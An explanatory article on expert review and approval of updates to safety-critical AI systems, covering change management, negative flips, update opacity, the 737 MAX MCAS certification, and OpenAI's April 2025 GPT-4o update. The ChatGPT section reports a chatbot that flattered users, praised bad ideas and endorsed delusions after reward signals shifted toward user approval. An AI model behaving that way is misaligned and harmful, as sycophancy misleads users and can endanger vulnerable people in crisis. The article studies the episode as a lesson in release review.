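# Expert review and approval of significant updates to safety-critical AI systems

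## What an update changes and how it is reviewed

A safety-critical AI system is one whose wrong output can contribute to death, injury or comparable serious harm. Examples include software that sorts stroke patients by urgency and software that drives a driverless car. The engineering term "safety-critical" is older than AI. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, applies it to flight controls, ventilators, train brakes and nuclear reactor shutdown systems.

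Developers keep changing AI systems after people have begun to depend on them. Each change requires a decision about whether the new version may replace the old one, and about who has the authority to approve it. In expert review and approval, that decision goes to people who know the activity the system serves, such as clinicians, pilots or process engineers, as well as to the people who built the software. Regulated industries had procedures for altering dangerous equipment long before machine learning, and much of the debate is about how well those procedures fit software whose behaviour comes from data.

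### What counts as an update

Developers usually update a model because conditions no longer match its training data. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives three medical examples. A hospital replaces its records software, and the same information arrives in a new format. Wealthier people move into a poor district and bring different diseases. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many more people ask their doctors about it. In all three cases, accuracy can fall even though the model has not changed. Developers commonly respond by retraining the model on newer data.

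An update is any change that can alter a deployed system's behaviour, so retraining is only the most obvious kind. The others include:

- a different model in place of the old one;
- new, relabelled or differently cleaned training data;
- a changed threshold, meaning the score at which the system raises an alarm or recommends an action;
- changed instructions, such as the standing text that a language model receives before each user's question;
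- changes in connected software or equipment, such as a scanner, a sensor or a code library;
- new conditions of use, such as another group of patients, a different workflow, or a move from advice to automatic decisions.

Some of these updates look trivial but change what the system recommends. Suppose a tool gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 and recommends transfer to a specialist hospital for scores above 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 leaves the model unchanged but changes the recommendation for every patient who scores between 0.6 and 0.7. The effects of retraining are also hard to predict. Hatherley cites evidence that extra training data can lower a model's overall accuracy or its accuracy for the worst-served group, and that training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

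A significant update is one that could affect safety or intended use enough to need formal review. Nobody proposes that a committee review every change. Each legal regime sets the threshold differently, as the later cases of a lung diagnosis model and of chemical plants show.

### The change management sequence

Change management is an organisation's procedure for proposing, assessing, approving, testing, releasing and recording changes. The National Academies committee observed that most safety standards and regulations already require it, along with new testing and certification after a change.

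*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an invented case in which an emergency department uses a tool that reads brain scans and patient data. The tool recommends treating the stroke on site, transferring the patient to a specialist centre, or monitoring the patient. After eight months, the hospital network upgrades its scanners' firmware, and the rate of false alarms changes slightly. The supplier wants to retrain the model on recent cases and reset the threshold. A full review of that update would run as follows.

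1. Request. The supplier writes down the proposed change and the reason for it.
2. Impact assessment. Someone analyses what the update could affect and which earlier safety evidence it invalidates. If recent scans now dominate the training data, the original results for elderly patients may no longer hold.
3. Acceptance criteria. The organisation fixes the test results that the update must reach, for instance no fall in the share of blocked large arteries that the tool detects. It does this before testing, because a team that has already seen the results can choose a pass mark to suit them.
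4. Testing. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare them case by case.
5. Expert review. Stroke physicians, imaging specialists, machine learning engineers and safety engineers examine the same evidence and question each other's assumptions.
6. Sign-off. A named person or body with authority over the release records a decision to allow or refuse it.
7. Staged release. The new version goes to one hospital first, or runs silently beside the old one while clinicians go on using the old one's output.
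8. Monitoring. Staff compare live behaviour with the test results and collect reports of errors and near misses.
9. Rollback. If the new version does harm, the organisation returns to the earlier one. That works only if someone has kept the earlier version in working order, together with whatever it needs to run.

Few updates go through all nine steps in full. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the system when an update alters its core behaviour or the hazards it faces. The impact assessment is therefore especially important, because an assessor who wrongly classes an update as minor removes most of the later checks before anyone has test results.

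The sequence also depends on updates arriving one at a time. Hatherley distinguishes occasional updates from "continuous" updating, in which the system is constantly trained on live data. A continuously updated system never has a finished version to sign off, so any approval has to cover the updating process and its limits in advance.

### Who does what

Five roles recur in the sequence. The proposer requests the change and may be a product manager, or a clinician who wants fewer false alarms. The developer builds and tests it. The domain expert has working knowledge of the activity and judges how a given error would affect a patient, a passenger or an industrial plant. The independent reviewer did not build the update and does not report to the people who did. The accountable approver signs off on the update and is responsible for the result.

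In a small company, one person may fill two of these roles, and some combinations do little harm. A domain expert can sensibly propose a change, for example, but a developer of the update cannot also be its independent reviewer. Expertise and independence are also separate qualities. A cardiologist employed by the supplier has expertise but is not independent, while an outside auditor who has never worked on a ward lacks the clinical expertise. Advising on an update is also different from approving it. OpenAI was able to release a ChatGPT update in April 2025 despite the misgivings of some of its expert testers because they had no power to block it.

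The National Academies committee wants the team that verifies a system to be independent of the teams that specify and build it, which is ordinary safety practice. For machine learning, where data determine behaviour, it also wants that team to set its own data requirements and have its own data collected. If the developers never gathered scans from patients over 80, a reviewer who uses their test set will not see any failures on those patients.

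### Why a better average score does not settle safety

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, the old model gets 900 right and the new one gets 920. These totals suggest that the update is a clear gain. A case-by-case comparison also shows which cases each model gets right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
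| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. Reviewers cannot tell from the net gain of 20 how many negative flips there were, because 20 fixes with no new errors would produce the same net gain, as would 100 fixes with 80 new errors.

Now suppose that 40 of the 1,000 cases are emergencies and that the old model got 36 of those right. If all 30 new errors fall among the 36, and none of the fixes helps the other four, the new model gets only 6 of the 40 emergencies right. Its accuracy on emergencies has dropped from 90 to 15 per cent, while its overall accuracy has risen from 90 to 92. But the 30 errors might equally be mix-ups between two labels that lead to the same treatment, which would harm nobody. The table would be identical in both situations. A developer can print out the 30 cases, but a domain expert is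 needed to judge how serious the errors are.

The expert may favour release. If the 50 fixes include missed emergencies and the 30 new errors are trivial, holding the update back is more dangerous than releasing it. The expert may also object to the test. If one real case in a thousand is an emergency, a random sample of 1,000 cases contains about one, which is too few to reliably measure how the system handles emergencies.

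Real updates do produce negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small language models with downloadable weights on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each update tested broke between 10 and 17 of those solutions. The study also looked for a signal that could flag such cases in use, when there is no answer key. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two versions diverged helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. These were benchmark questions rather than medical or industrial tasks, so the rates do not apply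 directly to those settings, but the result is evidence against relying on an automatic alarm to find new errors.

The way models are trained gives reason to expect trouble in rare cases, which include most emergencies. Training normally minimises the average error over all examples, and the National Academies committee points out that this tends to make models more accurate on common cases and less accurate on uncommon ones. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

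### Update opacity and learned trust

A person often reads the model's output and decides whether to follow it. That person has learned from experience when the model is reliable, and an update can suddenly make this knowledge wrong.

Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when expert users cannot tell why an updated system gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. This differs from the black-box problem, because a doctor may work well with a tool whose inner workings nobody understands as long as its behavior stays the same. Ferrario and Hatherley trace update opacity to three causes. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. Sometimes the record is in technical files that a clinician cannot reach in time. Sometimes the clinician has the record but cannot use it, because it describes model weights rather than which patients to double-check.

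In the stroke example, the retrained model scores slightly better overall and stays within its approved limits. It also recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about these changes keeps a patient under observation when the patient should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The supplier can show that the tool met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

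*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which online workers sorted objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they worked out the answer themselves. Accepting all the advice therefore earned nothing on average, and workers could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85 per cent. Teams did better if the update added no new errors, but if it moved the errors to new places, they did worse than teams whose AI had stayed at 80 per cent, because the workers had to learn the failures afresh. The researchers made the task artificial so that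 no worker could be an expert in it, and the results do not show how quickly an experienced clinician would notice a similar shift.

From this the researchers drew a measure of update compatibility: of the cases that the old model got right, the share that the new one also gets right. In the 1,000-case example it is 870 out of 900, or about 97 per cent. When Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 records and then again on 5,000, to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, the second model was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from 76 per cent down to 40. They also proposed a remedy, an extra penalty during retraining for errors on cases that the old model had answered correctly:

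new training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old model got right)

λ sets how much weight the developer gives to avoiding new errors. In the paper's tests, a moderate value improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while higher values reduced accuracy noticeably. But the compatibility score counts all new errors equally, so an update that introduces 30 missed emergencies scores 97 per cent, the same as one that introduces 30 harmless mix-ups.

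Ferrario and Hatherley assume that some behaviour will change and ask when users should be told. Announcing every update would give users too many notices. They propose keeping a set of measurements for the system, comparing the values after each update with those at first deployment, and informing users once the total difference passes a threshold. Suppose the measurements are overall accuracy and the share of patients over 75 for whom the tool recommends transfer. If accuracy goes from 0.92 to 0.93 and the transfer share from 0.20 to 0.28, the differences add up to 0.09, which would trigger a notice if the threshold were 0.05. If the supplier had tracked only accuracy, the difference would have been 0.01 and the doctors would not have been notified. The rule therefore depends on someone choosing to measure transfers among elderly patients, which is again a question for a domain expert.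 Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the proposal in a hospital, but they specify that the notice should be a short banner on the clinician's screen that names the affected patients, with fuller records for managers and auditors.

### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee considered whether machine learning can be used in safety-critical physical systems at all, which is a broader question than updates. Its central finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and little contact with each other. Safety engineers write a specification for each component, list the ways it can fail and trace every requirement to a test. For a learned component, the training examples in effect take the place of the written specification, and a reviewer cannot read a million images the way an engineer reads a list of requirements.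 Retraining on new data therefore changes the specification as well as the product.

The committee illustrates the gap by comparing a leading image recognition model, which got 97 per cent of a standard test right, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly ask for. Taken literally, these figures mean the model's error rate is thirty million times too high. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts errors per picture, while engineers usually state the second per hour of operation for a whole system. The committee's evidence also stops at the end of 2024, but better models have not removed the difficulty of proving such a rate by testing. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that errors occur less than once in a billion cases takes about three billion test cases without an error.

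The committee's answer is to stop relying on the model alone. Engineers can add radar and laser sensors for moments when the cameras fail, or have the model output an uncertainty estimate so that the vehicle slows down when uncertainty is high. A retrained model may recognise more pedestrians but give low uncertainty estimates when it is wrong, so the vehicle no longer slows down when it should. A machine learning engineer who looks only at recognition scores would pass that update, so the review has to include someone who knows that braking depends on the uncertainty estimate.

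The National Academies committee concluded that existing rules for changes to systems already in use need to expand to cover continuing model updates. It also called for something like the institutional review boards that approve medical research on human subjects before it begins and review it again as it proceeds. The committee offered this comparison as a judgement and cited no study of whether such boards would prevent accidents in engineered systems.

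## ChatGPT in 2025, when expert testers were overruled

OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot. By April 2025, about 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them were asking it about suicide or telling it about their delusions. A bad answer to such a person can contribute to a death, so ChatGPT is a safety-critical AI system in that part of its use. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of the company's expert testers had sensed that something was wrong, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

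Most of what is known about the review comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The document is candid, though OpenAI has an interest in how its own mistake is described. Later reporting supports most of the account but complicates one point.

### How OpenAI built the update

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result.

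The training has two stages. Engineers first train the model on good answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several scoring systems called reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and how heavily engineers weight each one shapes how the finished model behaves.

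The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad business idea. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer wins 0.78 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.66. Training then favors the flattering answer, even though neither signal has changed and each may be useful.

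Each adjustment had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, which is a good reason to review the combined model as well as its parts. But OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, so the failure must have come from what those evaluations measured and how much weight OpenAI gave each one.

### Which evidence could stop the release

The April candidate went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result in April | Could it block release? |
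|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, on stored test questions | Generally good | No such power described |
| Expert testing | How the model came across in long hands-on use | Some testers said it felt slightly off | No |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Passed | Yes |
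| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of real users | Users liked it | No such power described, but it decided the matter |

OpenAI ran further checks for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, only on models that might advance the frontier of AI capability. Among the routine checks, it called only the safety evaluations "blocking", and those mostly concerned people who set out to misuse the model, rather than sincere users whom the chatbot encourages in a bad idea. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used these tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

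OpenAI therefore treated the testers' complaint about flattery as a comment on tone when it decided whether to release the update. If OpenAI had classed flattery as a safety problem, the complaint would have fallen under the only category that could block a release.

The A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, was poorly suited to detecting flattery. People who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up, so the defect appeared in the results as a success. Like any small random sample, the test was also poor at detecting problems that affect few users. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is seven people in a test group of 10,000. Someone with a delusion may well be pleased when the chatbot endorses it.

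### The decision and the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the internal debate for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had produced many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The winner was a version that staff came to call HH, whose answers users preferred and which they were more likely to return to daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said that it felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and was too lavish in its praise. Three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

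OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and a good A/B test. It chose to launch, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" and does not name any person or body that signed off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for his product team.

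OpenAI already had a reason to distrust that measure. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not show that heavy use causes harm, because unhappy people may simply use the chatbot more. Either way, a rise in daily visits is weak evidence that an update is good for people.

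Users began complaining at once. The chatbot told one user that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". In examples that VentureBeat (2025) collected, it urged another to put $30,000 into a joke product and praised the clarity of a person pretending to have paranoid delusions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

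The rollback was quick compared with many industrial recalls, but the version it restored had a milder form of the same defect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those included GG, the restored March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses", which is true only in comparison with HH.

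The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show how excessive agreement can harm a vulnerable person, which the reviewers in April either did not know or did not take into account. The cases do not measure the harm done by the April update, which was in general use for only about four days.

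### Ignored, or never asked?

One reading of the episode is that OpenAI had good expert judgement and ignored it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, took this view when OpenAI published its account. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on testers. OpenAI's account supports him, since the company admits that it "should've paid closer attention" to the testers.

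The other reading is that nobody had asked the testers about flattery and that they were the wrong specialists to judge it. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, says that OpenAI told the testers to focus on tone and style. OpenAI did not write that, and the testers may have chosen that focus themselves.

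There is some evidence that the testers knew to look for sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, already had a section against it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). OpenAI says its testers were experienced model designers who had "internalized" that document. And if the three employees are right about the channel on sycophancy, the team had identified the problem before the launch. OpenAI's phrase about what was "flagged" is consistent with their account if it means that sycophancy was not on the list of things to test for, but not if it means that nobody raised the matter. The employees spoke anonymously and months later, but all three gave the same account, and it fits Altman's admission that earlier updates had the problem too.

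The first reading is right about the decision, since people with relevant knowledge objected and OpenAI gave more weight to a popularity measure. The second reading explains why the objection carried so little weight. Model designers can tell that a chatbot gushes, but they are not trained to judge how gushing affects someone in a manic episode, and OpenAI mentions no psychiatrist or psychologist among those who tested the April update. A clinician could have turned "it feels off" into a specific prediction, such as that the model would endorse a patient's decision to stop taking medication, and engineers could have tested that within hours.

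A clinician might have changed the outcome, because a concrete medical danger is harder to dismiss than a complaint about style. But the company's record gives some reason for doubt. Around 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Specialist knowledge inside a company has little effect on a release unless the release procedure requires someone to consult it.

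### The clinicians' update of October 2025

OpenAI then brought in the missing specialists. It reported that by August 2025 more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped build scoring guides for long conversations. On 3 October it updated the default model, then GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. It described the work later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

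OpenAI had assembled a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, worked on this project. Some wrote ideal answers to messages from people in distress. Others analysed the model's answers, rated how safe they were or commented on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, defining good and bad answers in three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and engineers used the guides to train and evaluate the model.

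For the final comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. OpenAI reported three kinds of result.

| Area | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: share of acceptable answers, August to October GPT-5 | OpenAI's estimate: fall in unsatisfactory answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
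| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

All three measures improved in every area, but the clinicians found smaller gains than the automated tests showed. On psychosis and mania, acceptable answers in the automated tests rose from 27 to 92 per cent, so bad answers fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of almost nine-tenths. The clinicians found a drop of about four-tenths, even though they were comparing the new model with an older one. The columns cover different conversations and baselines, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. One plausible reason for the gap is that a model can learn to satisfy a written policy more completely than it satisfies a psychiatrist. Language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and they judged answers against the same kind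 of written policy that had guided the training.

The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases. Some of that agreement is chance, since two graders who each rejected a fifth of all answers at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair", which seems about right. Letting one clinician's objection stop a release would therefore produce erratic decisions, and a pass mark based on clinical grades needs several graders per answer and a way to settle disputes. But the disagreement doesn't justify relying on user ratings instead, because in April those were consistent but misleading.

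The graders were also not fully independent. They did not build the model, but OpenAI recruited them, and some people in the same pool wrote the ideal answers. Outside evidence is consistent with the company's figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although GPT-5 could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

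### Advice without a veto

None of these clinicians could refuse a release. On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a separate council of outside specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as "to advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy use. It adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that clinicians from the larger pool shape and test the model's behaviour, but did not mention them approving it. The following spring, OpenAI again described experts as advisers. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), psychiatrists and psychologists "helped inform decisions" about a feature that keeps short notes on earlier signs of danger, advising on when the system should write a note and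 how long the model should take it into account.

One argument for this arrangement is that a clinician who knows about psychosis may not know about the other things people use ChatGPT for, and someone has to be responsible for the whole product. Clinicians' advice can also have lasting effects if it becomes a test. After October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for every later model, so each review now uses part of what the clinicians knew, even if no clinician takes part.

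The council's opposition was not enough on its own to stop OpenAI's planned "adult mode", which would have allowed erotic conversations. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed the plan, warning of unhealthy emotional dependence and of minors getting round the age checks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI did not shelve the plan until March, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several other pressures that had built up by then. Training the model to produce only legal material had proved difficult, the age-prediction system was wrong about one user in ten, and investors saw little profit for the risk. The article suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

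OpenAI has since moved some of this expertise inside the company. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists Sara Johansen of Stanford among the council's original members, and in 2026 OpenAI quoted her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. An employee in that position sees plans earlier and can argue against them more often than an outside adviser can, but Johansen is no longer an independent reviewer.

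### The promises of May 2025 and the releases that followed

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would block a release over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination, even if the evidence was a rough measure or a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

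OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to give notice. It now publishes safety scores with many updates to the default model, including scores that got worse. Without these scores, outsiders could not check its other promises. But the scores are hard to interpret. Willison complained in November 2025 that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its mental health and emotional reliance tests contain.

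There is little public evidence on sycophancy. The safety results published with the default models of November 2025 and August 2026 include no sycophancy score, though OpenAI may well test for it internally. Some users still complained of flattery in September 2026. A reporter tried five ways of provoking it for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, and the results did not support the complaints, but five trials by one person are weak evidence.

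The first test of OpenAI's promise to block releases came within weeks of the clinicians' update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the new default chat model of 12 November with the version of 3 October. The mental health score fell from 0.944 to 0.883, which means the failure rate rose from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent. The emotional reliance score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, a rise in failures from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. OpenAI called the declines slight and noted that the model still did much better than the August version. The tests use deliberately hard conversations, so failure rates in ordinary use are far lower. Early measurements on live users suggested a small improvement on mental health and a small decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further.

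By May 2026 OpenAI was testing new models in long simulated conversations, in which a program plays a person in distress and reacts to each answer. This addressed a weakness the Stanford psychiatrists had identified. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a decline in performance on emotional reliance that was not statistically significant, and no increase in bad answers to live users.

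The August 2026 release is harder to reconcile with the promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of simulation, the share of answers that broke the company's self-harm policy rose from 3.3 per cent for the outgoing default model to 9.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its two replacements. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline in performance was statistically significant but released the model anyway, saying that experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. It promised to monitor the model and investigate the discrepancy.

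There are respectable arguments for that decision. The simulated users were adversarial, the test left out the additional safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, and 0.901 was still better than the 0.852 that the default model had scored in May. The new model also made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors on the company's difficult test questions and did much better on tests of medical knowledge, so a delay would have made other users wait for those improvements. But OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that live experiments give imprecise results for such rare conversations, because the test groups are small and bad answers are uncommon. If such an experiment finds no increase, that is weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI gave good results from live users more weight than the testers' impressions in April 2025, and more weight than a formal safety test in August 2026.

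Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the month of the clinicians' update, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Neither memo is evidence that OpenAI repeated the training mistake of April, and user feedback is often informative. But the memos mean that the people weighing a drop in a safety score were also under instructions to increase use. A minimum score fixed before testing would limit the effect of such pressure on a release. In its 2026 documents, OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" but gives no minimum score for self-harm, so readers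 cannot tell how close 0.901 came to stopping the August release.

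## The Boeing 737 MAX, where no reviewer saw the whole change

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight control function that figured in both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, was not AI but conventional software that followed rules written by engineers. Boeing also gave it more control over the aircraft during development, before any airline flew the 737 MAX. But investigators have reconstructed in rare detail how the approval of that change went wrong. Hardly anyone who approved MCAS had seen all of it, whereas the testers OpenAI overruled on the ChatGPT update had tried the whole product.

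On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Three days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the 737 MAX in 2017, grounded it.

The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents their findings. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is more accusing than the 2019 report's, but the main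 facts are the same in both.

### How MCAS gained power

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a steep, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column went slack when it should have kept resisting the pilot's pull. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

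The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, which rarely happens in an airliner. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed when close to a stall, where the wing loses lift. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that worked at low speed and normal g-force and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could therefore set it off in ordinary flight.

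The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor's reading was wrongly high, MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilot had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times. Boeing had earlier built a gentler MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the tanker was part of the reason Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new.

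The larger limit also made the aircraft depend more on its pilots reacting quickly. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would counter a false activation within four seconds, after a little over one degree of movement. The original limit would have stopped the movement after about two seconds, however slowly the pilot reacted, but the new limit allowed it to continue for about nine seconds.

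### The analysis that Boeing did not redo

Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, under which the system worked only at high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks or failures in the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore required no new assessment. As a result, the assessment did not cover the most important consequence of the change, which was that one faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS during a normal climb.

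A separate Boeing analysis considered faulty sensors, but only the worst combination, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already classed that as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It never worked out what a single false reading would do, although single failures are much more likely. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment, a figure the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites.

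Boeing also made the risk look smaller by multiplying the probability of an MCAS failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. A fault with a probability of one in 10,000 could then meet a limit of one in ten million. The international team objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was never meant for this calculation.

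The FAA's rules for modified aircraft made the gap easy to miss. They required Boeing to reassess whatever it changed and whatever the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside both categories. But MCAS depended on that sensor, so a sensor fault that had once been manageable could now move the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding a third category for parts that affect the change. A review of an AI update could miss the same kind of dependency. For example, if a hospital starts letting a model's score trigger treatment automatically, errors from the scanner that feeds the model matter more, even though the scanner has not changed.

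### Who learned of the redesign

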